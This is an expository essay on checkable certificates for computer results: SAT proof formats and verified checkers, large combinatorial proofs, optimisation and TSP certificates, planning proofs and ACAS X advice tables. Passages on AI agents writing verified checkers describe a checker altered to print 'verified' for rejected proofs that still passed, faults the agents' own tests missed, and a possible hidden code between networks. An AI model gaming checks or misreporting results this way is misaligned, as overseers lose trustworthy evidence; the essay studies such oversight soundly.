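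DRAT, for years the standard format for these logs, lists the clauses that the solver adds and the old ones it deletes to save memory. The checker has to search for the clauses that produce each contradiction, which is slow when there are millions of clauses. LRAT, a later format, numbers the clauses and adds hints that list which ones to use, in order. For example, the LRAT line "5 1 0 1 2 0" adds clause 5, which consists only of x (written as 1), and gives clauses 1 and 2 as hints. Each 0 marks the end of a list.

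Both formats also allow a step that does not follow from the earlier clauses. Such a step may remove some solutions, but if the formula has any, at least one must remain. Mathematicians reason this way when they say "without loss of generality", for example when two colours are interchangeable and they call the first one red.

### Verified checkers

Because LRAT checkers only follow hints, they can be small enough to prove correct with a proof assistant. The proof shows that if the checker accepts a log, the formula is unsatisfiable. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced LRAT and two verified checkers. One of them ran almost as fast as DRAT-trim, the usual unverified program for checking DRAT logs. The proof for a later checker, cake_lpr, extends to its machine code.

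Unverified checkers can be easy to fool. Philipp found that lrat-check, which comes with DRAT-trim, accepts a contradiction entered in the log without any hints. DRAT-trim itself treats numbers with a leading zero as octal, so it reads "-010" as −8, and this made it accept a false proof.

Even a verified checker can only confirm a proof about the formula it receives. Sundance, a new solver, ignored commands in its input file to drop certain conditions. It then produced a valid proof that the full list of conditions was contradictory, when it should have tested only the remaining ones. Philipp's verified checker correctly accepted this proof. An overseer should therefore give the checker the original formula, not the solver's version of it.

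Philipp had AI agents, mostly copies of Claude Opus 5.5, write new checkers and prove them correct. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but not the code or proofs. The agents first wrote a reference checker for LRAT in Isabelle, then a faster one that a separate program verifier confirmed to be correct. On one processor thread, the fast checker keeps up with the fastest unverified program and is about eight times as fast as cake_lpr. Its guarantee is somewhat weaker than cake_lpr's because the fast checker relies on an ordinary compiler.

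A version of the checker deliberately altered to print "verified" for every proof it rejected still passed verification, because the proof covered the checker's decision but not the message it printed. The agents then extended the proof to the choice of message, though the few lines that print it are still part of the trusted base. Philipp found several faults that the agents' own tests had missed, and concludes that only checks the agents cannot influence count as evidence. Nearly all of the agents ran on the same model, so those reviewing the work may also have shared blind spots with those that wrote it.

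### The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem

The numbers 3, 4 and 5 form a Pythagorean triple because 3² + 4² = 5². Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether the positive whole numbers can each be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour.

Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that the positive whole numbers cannot be coloured with two colours so that no three numbers satisfying a² + b² = c² share a colour. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, and a computer can check it in a second, but none exists for the numbers up to 7,825.

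To translate the problem into logic, the team gave each number a variable that is true for red and false for blue, and each triple two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, one clause requires at least one of the numbers to be red and the other requires at least one to be blue. The team then simplified the formula by removing any triple with a number that occurs in no other triple, because that number can be coloured last so that the three don't all match. Removing a triple may leave other numbers in only one triple, so the team repeated the step until no more triples could be removed. This left 3,745 of the 6,494 numbers.

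The formula was still far too hard to solve in one piece. The team split it into cases by choosing a number, considering red and blue separately, and then splitting each case again. A program produced a million cases in about 17 minutes, and further splitting turned them into billions. The team estimated that the problem would take about 300,000 CPU hours (hours of work by one processor core) with the program's standard method for choosing numbers. A method tuned to this problem took 35,000, or about two days on 800 cores.

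The proof has three parts. One covers the simplifications, another rules out each of the million cases, and the last shows that the cases leave nothing out. The three parts together take up almost 200 terabytes in DRAT format. Checking the million cases took about 16,000 CPU hours.

Even with specialised compression, the proof took up 14 terabytes, so the team published the 68-gigabyte list of cases instead. Anyone with this list can rebuild the proof by running the solver on the cases, which takes about 13,000 CPU hours. Checking the proof takes another 16,000. The list saves the overseer the work of deciding how to split the problem, but they still have to repeat much of the search. The list doesn't have to come from a trusted source, because a bad list would only lead to a proof that fails the check. But *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) reports that the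 download link was dead by August 2026.

Heule and colleagues call proofs like this "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view, but the computation did show why the colouring fails at 7,825. Because the colours are interchangeable, we can assume 2,520 is red. In every valid colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are then red, while 625 and 7,800 are blue. But 5180² + 5865² and 625² + 7800² both equal 7825², so 7,825 can be neither red nor blue. This last step is easy to follow, but only the search shows that the four numbers must have those colours.

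The proof covers the choice of red for 2,520 but not the program that translated the problem into logic. That program has 19 lines, so a careful reader can check it by hand.

### Schur number five

In another colouring problem, no number may be the sum of two numbers of its own colour, or of one such number added to itself. Two colours are enough for the numbers 1 to 4, but not for 1 to 5. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. Now 5 cannot be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5.

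The k-th Schur number is the largest number that can be reached with k colours. The first four are 1, 4, 13 and 44. Heule (2017) proved in *Schur Number Five* that the fifth is 160. A colouring up to 160 had been known since 1994, so Heule had to show that none reaches 161. The solver covered more than ten million cases in just over 14 CPU years, which took less than three days on a cluster. The compressed proof takes up more than two petabytes, or 2,000 terabytes.

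The symmetry argument is harder here. Five colours can be rearranged in 120 ways, so an unaided solver would repeat its work up to 120 times. Heule added clauses that fix the order of the colours, but a mistake in them could have ruled out valid solutions. The checked proof therefore includes a section that justifies these clauses, using almost a million added clauses. This section takes up 35 megabytes, a tiny fraction of the proof.

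The proof covered everything except some ordinary file handling and about a dozen lines of code that translated the problem. The verified checker wrote out each formula as it had read it, and a standard tool compared this copy with the original. This guards against the kind of mismatch that occurred with Sundance.

### An empty hexagon in every set of 30 points

The two colouring problems are already about whole numbers, so translating them into logic leaves little room for error. Geometry problems are harder to translate. Heule and Scheucher (2024), in *Happy Ending*, proved that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. An arrangement of 29 points without such a hexagon was already known, so 30 is the smallest number that guarantees one.

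Points can be placed in infinitely many ways, and a SAT solver cannot work with coordinates. Heule and Scheucher instead numbered the points from left to right and gave each of the 4,060 groups of three a variable that records whether the third point lies above or below the line through the other two. The values of these variables determine which points lie inside which triangles, and so whether a hexagon is empty.

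Heule and Scheucher estimated that a direct translation of the problem into a logical formula would take about 1,000 CPU years to solve. For every possible hexagon, that formula requires at least one of the 20 triangles formed by its corners to contain a point. They noticed that a single triangle can be enough. Call the corners a to f, in order around the hexagon, and suppose triangle ace is empty. If triangle abc contains points, replacing b with the one nearest to the line ac gives a smaller hexagon in which this corner triangle is empty. The same works for the corner triangles at d and f. The result is an empty hexagon, so the formula only needs to require a point in triangle ace.

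With this and other improvements, the computation took 17,300 CPU hours, including the checking. Heule and Scheucher designed the split into 312,418 cases by hand because an automatic tool had done it badly. The solver produced 180 terabytes of LRAT proofs and sent each one to cake_lpr, which checked it as it arrived, so the team did not have to store them.

But the improvements were geometric arguments, and a mistake in one could have made the formula unsatisfiable even if the theorem were false. Heule and Scheucher tested the triangle argument for up to 12 points and a symmetry argument for up to 10. The results were encouraging, but larger tests would have taken too much computation, so neither argument was tested at the 30 points in the theorem.

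*Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number* (Subercaseaux, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024) closed this gap in Lean by starting from the standard definition of a convex shape and proving that any 30 points without an empty hexagon would give values that satisfy the formula. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no such points exist. The proof does not need the converse, and some combinations of "above" and "below" match no real arrangement of points. The solver ruled those out too, which took extra time but did not affect the proof's validity.

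The work took experienced Lean users about 300 hours. It exposed a small error in the original symmetry argument, which assumed that the ratio x/y grows from one point to the next when only y/x does. The error was easy to fix and the theorem still holds, but it was in the part of the proof that no solver log covers. Luís Cruz-Filipe and colleagues had earlier verified the solution of the Pythagorean problem in Coq.

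Subercaseaux and colleagues also adapted their formula to a related theorem about hexagons that may contain other points. The author who made the change did not understand that part of the proof, but was fully confident in the result because Lean had checked every step.

### From a verdict to a theorem

One step in the hexagon proof was still informal. Subercaseaux and colleagues ran the solver again on the formula that their Lean program produced, and cake_lpr accepted the proofs. They then added this result to Lean as an axiom. Lean could not verify that the formula cake_lpr had checked was the one in the theorem.

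Szeider's tool, lrat-catcher, runs a verified checker inside Lean while the solver is working, and the exact formula appears in the resulting theorem. Nobody has to store the proof or trust its source, because a damaged or forged log can only make the check fail. Szeider solved the hexagon problem again and checked all 174 terabytes this way without a failure. But an early version of the tool used the same Lean name for the data from every case, and the recorded results cannot all be true of the same data. Szeider therefore does not claim the theorem, and fixing the fault would require solving the whole problem again.

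The tool did produce complete theorems for five other problems. One concerns the smallest number of queens that can attack every square of a chessboard. For a 16 × 16 board, a standard reference listed 43 essentially different ways to place them. Rostami and Bright corrected the number to 371 in 2025, and Szeider's theorem confirms the correction.

These theorems rely on compiled code, the Lean feature that also made the short false "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem possible. The largest depends on more than 900,000 extra axioms, each recording that one run of the checker succeeded. The number of axioms matters less than it seems, because they all depend on the same compiler.

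### Checking takes about as long as solving

The table shows CPU hours. The van der Waerden problem is to colour the whole numbers from 1 up to some limit red or blue without three evenly spaced red numbers or 18 evenly spaced blue ones, which becomes impossible when the limit reaches 312. The Keller problem is about tiling space with cubes.

| Problem | Solving | Checking | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
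| Pythagorean triples (Heule and colleagues) | 35,000 | 16,000 | 200 terabytes |
| Schur number five (Heule) | 123,000 | 316,000 | 2,000 terabytes, compressed |
| Van der Waerden number (Szeider) | 4,045 | 1,087 | 26 terabytes |
| Keller graph (Szeider) | 51 | 199 | 0.8 terabytes |

Finding hints took more than half of the checking time for Schur number five because the solver had written its log in DRAT. Newer solvers can write LRAT directly. For the hexagon, Szeider estimates that checking took about a fifth of the solving time. The Keller problem is an exception because its symmetry argument accounts for 180 of the 199 hours.

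A solver's log saves far less time than the certificate for the eight-turn game, because it grows with the number of clauses the solver learns. As with the chess tables, the main gain is in trust. Checking a proof as the solver produces it also removes the need to store it, but anyone who later doubts the result has to run the solver again.

### One sentence or 63 megabytes

If ten pigeons sit in nine holes, some hole contains at least two of them. A person sees this at once by counting. Szeider gave a solver the same problem written as a formula, and the solver's log was 63 megabytes.

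The solver could not have avoided a long proof with the steps it used. Every step that unit propagation can check breaks down into a single rule, resolution, which derives "A or B" from "x or A" and "not x or B". Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of any resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with the number of holes, as *Exponential Resolution Lower Bounds for Weak Pigeonhole Principle and Perfect Matching Formulas* (2019) recounts. Adding more pigeons makes the claim more obvious, but a resolution proof for n holes still needs on the order of 2 to the power n^(1/3) steps however many pigeons there are, according to Raz in *P ≠ NP, Propositional Proof Complexity, and Resolution Lower Bounds*.

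Short proofs become possible if the proof language allows new definitions. Stephen Cook gave one in 1976. Suppose ten pigeons sit in nine holes with no sharing. Remove the last pigeon and the last hole, and if another pigeon was in that hole, move it to the hole the last pigeon left. Now nine pigeons sit in eight holes, still with no sharing. Repeating this eventually leaves two pigeons in one hole, which is a contradiction.

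To write this in logic, the proof introduces a variable for "pigeon i is in hole j after the move". The variable is true if pigeon i was already in hole j, or if pigeon i was in the last hole and the last pigeon was in hole j. Each round needs new such variables, but the whole proof's length is only polynomial in the number of pigeons.

Resolution with such definitions is called extended resolution. Heule and colleagues note that DRAT is equally powerful, apart from polynomial differences in proof length. A clause that defines a new variable cannot remove the last solution, so DRAT allows it. DRAT, the format used for the 200-terabyte proof, could therefore express Cook's argument, but a solver would have to come up with the definitions.

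Other additions to the proof language may not help. Resolution over parities adds statements about whether the number of true variables in a group is odd or even. *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle* (2026) shows that this system still needs exponentially long proofs for a version of the pigeonhole problem in which each pigeon's hole is written as a binary number.

The size of a proof therefore reflects the proof language and the search method as well as the theorem. Nobody has shown that the Pythagorean result needs close to 200 terabytes. Researchers have not even found a family of formulas that provably needs very long proofs in extended resolution. An AI system good at inventing definitions might greatly shorten some of these proofs, and an overseer would not have to trust it, because the same checkers could check the shorter proofs.

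Heule and colleagues leave open whether their theorem has a proof that people can read. They suspect that for any number of colours, not just two, a single-coloured triple eventually becomes unavoidable. But they consider it possible that the statement for each number of colours has only giant proofs like theirs, and that these grow so quickly as colours are added that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove the general statement.

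## Optimal schedules and routes that come with certificates

Factories and delivery companies need their plans by a deadline, whereas mathematicians can wait until someone has checked a theorem. Many of these businesses use an optimiser, a program that searches for the cheapest or most profitable plan. Some optimisers also supply numbers that can be used to prove that no better plan exists. For the simplest planning problems, this proof is two lines long.

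### Prices that prove a plan is best

A workshop makes chairs and tables. A chair takes 1 board and 3 hours of work and earns €30. A table takes 2 boards and 2 hours and earns €40. With 14 boards and 18 hours, the best plan is 2 chairs and 6 tables, which uses all the boards and hours and earns €300.

To prove this, put a price of €15 on each board and €5 on each hour:

- The resources in a chair are worth 15 + 3 × 5 = €30, and those in a table are worth 2 × 15 + 2 × 5 = €40, so neither product earns more than the resources it uses.
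- All the resources together are worth 14 × 15 + 18 × 5 = €300, so no plan can earn more than €300.

This is a linear program, a problem in which earnings and resource use grow in proportion to the quantities, and the quantities may be fractions. The prices are its dual solution. Let c list what each product earns, b the amount of each resource, and A how much of each resource each product uses. Quantities q ≥ 0 are possible if Aq ≤ b, and prices p ≥ 0 are valid if pA ≥ c. Then c·q ≤ pAq ≤ p·b for every possible plan q. By the duality theorem, if a best plan exists, some valid prices make p·b equal to what that plan earns. The certificate is short because it needs only one price per resource, however many plans there are.

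An overseer doesn't need to know where the prices came from, because wrong prices cannot prove a false claim. At €16 a board, the first line still holds and the second gives a limit of €314, which is true but too weak to be useful. At €14 a board, a chair's resources are worth only €29, so the first line fails.

The prices also help explain the plan. Each extra board would let the workshop earn €15 more, up to 18 boards. Beyond that, labour is the only limit, so more boards would add nothing to earnings.

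### Why whole numbers need cases

Suppose the workshop loses one board and one hour, leaving 13 boards and 17 hours. The same prices now give a limit of €280, but only a plan of 2 chairs and 5½ tables reaches it. The best whole-number plan is 1 chair and 6 tables, for €270, but the prices don't rule out a better one.

Branch and bound, the standard method for such problems, splits them into cases and finds new prices for each:

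- **At most 5 tables.** Put a price of €10 on each hour and €20 on each of the five permitted tables. A chair then uses €30 and a table €40, and everything together is worth 17 × 10 + 5 × 20 = €270.
- **At least 6 tables.** Put a price of €30 on each board. The boards are worth €390, but each table uses €60 of boards and earns only €40. Six tables lose at least €120 this way, so no plan earns more than €270.

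Larger problems need cases within cases, which form a tree, and every leaf needs its own prices. The tree can be enormous even when the answer is obvious. In 1974 Robert Jeroslow considered the problem of choosing some of n items, where n is odd and each item counts 2, so that the total is exactly n. This is impossible because a sum of twos is even. But a program that decides on one item at a time, and allows fractions of the undecided items, finds no contradiction until it has chosen more than half of the items or ruled out more than half. With 101 items, its tree has at least 2⁵¹ leaves, or about two million billion.

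A cutting plane can avoid some of this branching. It is an extra limit that every whole-number plan satisfies but some fractional plans do not. In the workshop, a chair and a table each use four units of boards and hours combined, and 30 units are available. That is enough for 7½ items, so a whole-number plan can include at most seven. If we price each item at €20 and each board at €10, a chair uses €30 and a table uses €40. No plan can use more than 7 × 20 + 13 × 10 = €270, and we can calculate this limit without splitting the problem into cases. Ralph Gomory showed in 1958 that cuts alone can solve any problem of this kind, though the number of cuts can grow exponentially. Most solvers combine cuts with branching.

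### A certificate format for integer programs

Linear programs restricted to whole numbers are integer programs. In 2017 Kevin Cheung, Ambros Gleixner and Daniel Steffy published VIPR, a general certificate format for them. It resembles the logs of SAT solvers, but each line is an inequality and the checker does exact arithmetic. For x chairs and y tables, the argument by cases looks like this:

1. x + 2y ≤ 13 (boards)
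2. 3x + 2y ≤ 17 (hours)
3. y ≤ 5 (assumption)
4. y ≥ 6 (assumption)
5. 30x + 40y ≤ 270 (10 times line 2 plus 20 times line 3)
6. 30x + 40y ≤ 270 (30 times line 1 minus 20 times line 4)
7. 30x + 40y ≤ 270 (lines 5 and 6, since a whole number satisfies line 3 or line 4)

The checker tracks the assumptions behind each line and accepts the last line only if it no longer depends on any. Another kind of step rounds a limit down, as in the argument about seven items.

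The exact arithmetic matters because ordinary solvers work with rounded decimals. By default, the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX also report a plan as optimal once it is within 0.01% of the best bound they have found.

AI systems now prove optimality too. In November 2026, Rybin gave open problems to single agents running on OpenAI's GPT 6.2 Astra and told each to design its own algorithm (*GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (Radar Digital, 2026) lists three integer programs that the agents settled in 11 to 34 minutes. One was a packing problem for which the Gurobi solver had found the best solution in 2019, after about 11 hours on 48 threads, but had not proved it optimal.

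According to Rybin, the agents' answers mixed tree searches, custom shortcuts and specially designed proofs. An overseer needs a certificate more when an answer comes from a program written for one problem, because that program lacks the track record an established solver has built over years of use. Rybin does not mention any certificate files in the note.

### The shortest tour of 85,900 cities

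Prices can also prove that a tour is the shortest in the travelling salesman problem. Each link between two cities gets a value from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the tour uses it, and the values at each city must add up to 2. The shortest solution under these rules may be several separate loops, so the subtour inequality requires the values of the links leaving any group of cities to add up to at least 2. In 1954 George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson used such rules to find the shortest tour of 49 US cities. Their proof was a list of prices that gave a lower bound equal to the tour's length, and it was short enough to check by hand.

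The tour of 85,900 "cities" comes from a chip-design problem at Bell Laboratories. The program Concorde solved it in 2005 and 2006, and the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* still listed it as the largest solved instance in 2022. The search took more than 136 years of processor time, so hardly anyone could repeat it. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) presents a 32-megabyte certificate that can be checked without repeating the search. It contains the tour, 18,312 inequalities, the tree of cases and a set of dual values for each leaf. Checking it took 568.9 hours (about 24 days) on one processor, roughly 1/2,000 of the search time.

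| Step of the check | Time |
|---|---|
| Match 17,135 inequalities to known types | 1.8 seconds |
| Prove 826 unfamiliar inequalities | 568.5 hours |
| Rule out links that no shorter tour could use | 24 minutes |
| Check the bound at every leaf | 70 seconds |

The program spent nearly all its time checking cuts that Concorde had generated during the search and that fit no known type. To check most of them, it merges the cities that the cut's inequality treats alike and solves a much smaller traveling salesman problem. For the remaining 351, it uses stored proofs or matches with other inequalities. Storing more proofs would have made the check faster but the file much larger.

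Before any branching, the prices give a lower bound of 142,381,678.19 units on the length of any tour. The known tour is 142,382,641 units long, so the gap is about 963. The prices also give, for each link, a minimum amount by which any tour using that link must exceed the bound. If that amount is larger than the gap, no shorter tour can use the link. This rules out all but 265,259 of the 3.7 billion links. The tree then raises the bound above 142,382,640 in every case. Since all tour lengths are whole numbers, no tour is shorter than the known one.

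The prices came from software that rounds its results, so some were slightly invalid. The checker corrects them in exact arithmetic, which weakens the bound a little but keeps it true. An overseer therefore has to trust the checker's 6,646 lines of C code, but not the software that found the prices. HOL Light's kernel has less than a tenth as many lines. Applegate and colleagues expected people to read the checker's code and did not prove it correct.

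### Newer tours and larger ones

In March 2025 William Cook and colleagues proved that a walking tour of 81,998 South Korean bars was the shortest possible, the largest such problem solved with distances from a road map. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, the work took about 44 years of processor time and the search tree had 2,121 subproblems. Solving a tour of 49,603 US historic sites in 2016 had taken 231 years and 830,505 subproblems. For the Korean tour, the team tried 16 ways of splitting each subproblem before choosing one, which slowed each split but made the tree far smaller. They note they may also have been lucky with this example.

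The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Data* offers the tour and the locations for download, and the 22-gigabyte table of walking times on request. It lists no certificate, so an overseer who wanted to confirm that the tour is optimal would have to repeat much of the computation.

The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* gives a walking time of 178 days, 1 hour, 56 minutes and 17 seconds. Based on the travel times estimated by mapping software, no other order of visits is even one second shorter. A closed footpath could change the real answer.

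For the largest problems, a bound may have to replace a proof of optimality. Nobody has proved which tour of a set of 1,904,711 places around the world is shortest, but the University of Waterloo reports a bound showing that one known tour is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible tour.

Certificates for tours are not always small. Vercesi and Buchanan (2026), in *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints*, constructed problems where the number of subtour inequalities needed grows exponentially with the number of cities. If any one of these is left out, the remaining inequalities allow a set of separate loops shorter than the best tour. Concorde's solving time on these problems also grows exponentially. Other kinds of inequality might still give shorter proofs, much as new definitions do for the pigeonhole problem.

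### Proving that no plan exists

A planner is a program that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Anyone can check a plan by working through its steps, but a claim that no plan exists needs a certificate. Salomé Eriksson, Gabriele Röger and Malte Helmert described one in 2017. It is a set of states that contains the starting state, contains no state where the goal is met, and has no action leading out of it.

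Suppose a warehouse robot has to enter a locked room, and the only key is inside. The set consists of every state in which the door is locked, the key is inside and the robot is outside. The robot can drive around and move boxes, but it cannot unlock the door without the key, so no action leads out of the set. The set may contain billions of states, but its description takes one line that a person can follow. In harder problems the description may be a large decision diagram that only a program can check, like Hurd's for chess endings.

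Esther Mugdan, Remo Christen and Eriksson extended certificates to optimal plans in 2023. If costs are whole numbers, a plan that costs 20 is optimal exactly when no plan costs 19 or less. These certificates assume that every action has a known result, which is not the case in aircraft collision avoidance.

### Why the satellite did not take the picture

People who work with a schedule often want to know why it leaves something out. *Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) uses the scheduling solver to answer this question for satellites that photograph the Earth. To explain why an order was rejected, the program adds a rule that forces the order into the schedule. If no schedule is then possible, the program removes each rule in turn, discarding it if the problem is still impossible without it and restoring it otherwise. This leaves a small set of rules that can't all be satisfied together, but could be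 if any one of them were removed.

Khan's test had three satellites, ten orders and a single ground station, on Svalbard in the Arctic. Two of the satellites never come within range of Svalbard, so they cannot send their pictures down. The third can, but it starts with 1.6 gigabytes of free storage and each order needs 1.8. The solver scheduled one order, left out two in favour of more valuable ones and found the other seven impossible.

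For those seven, the program cited an average of 2.1 rules and never more than three. All 15 citations passed the checks, and a change aimed at the cited rules made each order possible. Eight runs with different random seeds gave the same answers.

Khan compared these answers with those of a program that uses only the finished schedule. The program checks each chance to take the picture separately and reports the obstacles for the chance with the fewest. For two of the seven orders, it listed both a lack of storage and a missing ground contact as causes, although the lack of storage alone was enough to rule out the orders. An operator who believed this answer might have paid for a ground contact that would not help.

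Three other orders could have gone to either kind of satellite, and the program reported only the missing contact. Khan considers this the more serious failure, because a partial diagnosis can lead to a fix that has no effect. In this test, though, removing either obstacle made the order possible, so an operator who acted on the partial answer would have succeeded and only missed the option of freeing storage, which might have been cheaper.

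The study is small. It used one test problem, which Khan designed to produce such conflicts, and the 29% represents two orders. Khan also judged the other program against the certificates themselves. Khan expects that a program that looked at every chance to take the picture would make fewer of these errors. No satellite operators took part, so the study does not show whether the answers help people decide.

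The method also finds a conflict with no unnecessary parts, but there may be other conflicts, including smaller ones. If an order faces two separate conflicts, fixing the one in the answer leaves the other. The answers took 440 milliseconds to compute, compared with 6 for the schedule. In a larger test with 200 orders, explaining the rejections took 14 minutes.

### One rejected option and the whole plan

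Khan's conflicts are short because each concerns a single order that cannot fit. An overseer can check a conflict without looking at the rest of the schedule. In the workshop example, the answer to "why not 2 chairs and 6 tables?" is equally short. That plan needs 14 boards, and the workshop has 13.

Checking the rejection of an option takes more work when the option is possible but worse. For the two orders that lost out to others, Khan's program reports which orders they would displace and how much value the schedule would lose. That loss depends on the best schedule that includes the rejected order, so checking it requires a separate bound on the value of all such schedules. For example, the workshop could earn €260 by making 2 chairs and 5 tables. To know that no plan with two or more chairs earns more, the overseer needs the limit of seven items. If at least two of the seven are chairs,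 the most they can earn is 2 × 30 + 5 × 40 = €260.

Reasons against individual options do not prove that the plan is best. An overseer could get a correct reason against each of a thousand routes through 20 cities and still have almost all the routes left to ask about. A system that chose which alternatives to discuss could also leave out one that is better than its plan. A bound applies to every alternative at once, and it makes the reasons against individual options easy to compute. In the 85,900-city problem, comparing each link's surcharge with the gap ruled out more than 99.99% of the links.

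### Putting certificates into words

The person who has to act on a certificate may not understand it, even if it is short. In June 2026, Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo of J.P. Morgan proposed a way to test whether a description of a certificate in words is faithful. In *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, they trained one neural network to turn a certificate into a short text and a second to rebuild the certificate from the text alone. An ordinary program then compares the two certificates. If the text mentions a step that was not in the original, that step should appear in the rebuilt version and make the comparison fail.

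The researchers tested this on 420 certificates about financial procedures, such as a path from one stage of a customer check to another. The small network's texts passed in 90.0% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the best pair of general-purpose language models, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The test was uneven because, for many certificates, the small network tried 37 settings and used the comparison program to choose among the results, while the language models had one attempt. With a single setting, the small network's texts passed only 61.7% of the time.

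Of the 42 texts that failed, 33 had just one wrong fact. Some failures may have been false alarms, because the second network also failed on 3.6% of reference texts that were known to be correct. It would be worse if a faulty text passed, which might happen if the second network guessed the right certificate. To test whether the second network used the texts, the researchers shuffled the words, and the pass rate fell from 61.7% to 6.2%. The drop makes a hidden code between the networks unlikely, but it does not show that the second network never guesses.

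A text passes if the rebuilt certificate contains nothing wrong, so a truthful text can pass even if it leaves out a necessary step of the proof. The comparison does not check whether the original certificate is valid, which requires a separate checker. People who run the procedures found the texts clear, but the researchers have not yet done a formal study with readers.

The method suits certificates that are already small, such as Khan's conflicts among two or three rules. A complete description of the 85,900-city certificate would take thousands of pages.

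## Aircraft collision avoidance computed by a table

The certificates for schedules and tours rely on every choice having a known result. But a pilot who hears "climb" may respond at once, after five seconds or not at all, and the other aircraft may change course in the meantime. ACAS X, a system for preventing mid-air collisions, handles this uncertainty with a table of advice that a computer optimises in advance. The advice is the best for a mathematical model of flight, but nobody has proved that it is best for real aircraft. The existing proofs establish only safety, meaning that following the advice keeps aircraft apart if they and their pilots behave as assumed.

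### Rules written by hand

After collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Los Angeles in 1986, the US Congress required airliners to carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. Large aircraft worldwide must now carry it.

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how TCAS chooses its advice. TCAS extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and estimates how soon they will be closest and how far apart they will be then. If both the time and the distance are small, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds, and chooses the direction that gives more separation. It then picks the gentlest vertical speed that gives enough separation.

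An engineer can explain each of these steps, but TCAS also has many special rules to allow for sensor errors and differences between pilots. These rules are hard to change. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that version 7.1 contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate.

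Readable rules can still be wrong. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. TCAS had advised one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. Telling the second crew to climb instead would have prevented the collision, but TCAS's rules did not allow that reversal in this situation. Engineers later added a rule for such cases.

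### Computing the advice backwards

The developers of ACAS X, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and other organisations, replaced these rules with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state, and the penalties. The penalty is very high for a near-collision and low for an alert, with further penalties for reversing or strengthening the advice. Dynamic programming then finds the action with the lowest expected total penalty in every state, working backwards from the moment when the aircraft would meet.

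In a small example of the method, an aircraft can be in one of three states: level with an approaching intruder, one step above it, or two steps above it. It has two moves left before they meet. If it is level with the intruder when they meet, the two collide, which carries a penalty of 1,000. Before each move, the system can stay silent with no penalty or advise a climb with a penalty of 10.

A climb raises the aircraft by one step 90% of the time and otherwise leaves it where it is. (From two steps up, it has no effect.) Without advice, the aircraft drifts:

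- From level, it stays level 80% of the time and rises one step 20% of the time.
- From one step up, it stays there 80% of the time, and rises or sinks one step 10% of the time each.
- From two steps up, it stays there 90% of the time and sinks one step 10% of the time.

The calculation starts with the last move. From one step up, silence has a 10% chance of ending in a collision, so its expected penalty is 100. A climb has a penalty of 10 and rules out a collision, so it is the better choice and the state gets a value of 10. From level, the expected penalty is 800 for silence and 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 110 for a climb, so the value is 110. From two steps up, silence has an expected penalty of zero.

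These values become the costs of arriving in each state after the first move. For an aircraft one step up with two moves left, the choices are:

- **Silence:** 0.1 × 110 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 19
- **Climb:** 10 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 11

The best advice is to climb. If an alert costs 60 instead of 10, the same calculation gives 64 for silence and 66 for a climb, so it is better to wait. The full results are:

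| Position | Two moves left, alert costs 10 | Last move, alert costs 10 | Two moves left, alert costs 60 | Last move, alert costs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Climb (30) | Climb (110) | Climb (130) | Climb (160) |
| One step up | Climb (11) | Climb (10) | Silence (64) | Climb (60) |
| Two steps up | Silence (1) | Silence (0) | Silence (6) | Silence (0) |

From one step up, waiting reduces the average number of alerts from 1.1 to 0.9 but raises the chance of a collision from zero to 1%. Each table is optimal for its own costs, and an overseer cannot determine from the mathematics which costs are right.

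The 2012 version of ACAS X needed up to 10 million states. The possible paths through them outnumber the particles in the universe, but dynamic programming filled the 300-megabyte table in about ten minutes on an ordinary computer. An overseer could easily confirm that the advice is optimal under the model, either by checking each entry against the entries it leads to, as with a chess table, or by running the computation again.

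Some of the advice surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. When the two aircraft are at nearly the same height, the table sometimes delays an alert. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that waiting shows which aircraft will end up higher, so the system avoids giving advice it would later have to reverse.

The advice can also reflect a flaw in the model. In a simplified version, the table gives no alerts in the last five seconds before a collision, because every pilot in the model takes exactly five seconds to respond. A faster pilot might still avoid the collision, so the full model includes a range of response times.

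### Tuning the costs

People had to choose the costs, largely by trial and error. Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of tuning over fifteen months. In each round, the team computed a table, simulated its advice, listed what experts disliked about the results, and then changed the costs for the next round. The first three versions gave fewer alerts than TCAS but more of the disruptive kind, which tell a pilot to climb or descend. The team raised the general cost of an alert and added a cost for advice that differs greatly from the aircraft's current vertical speed.

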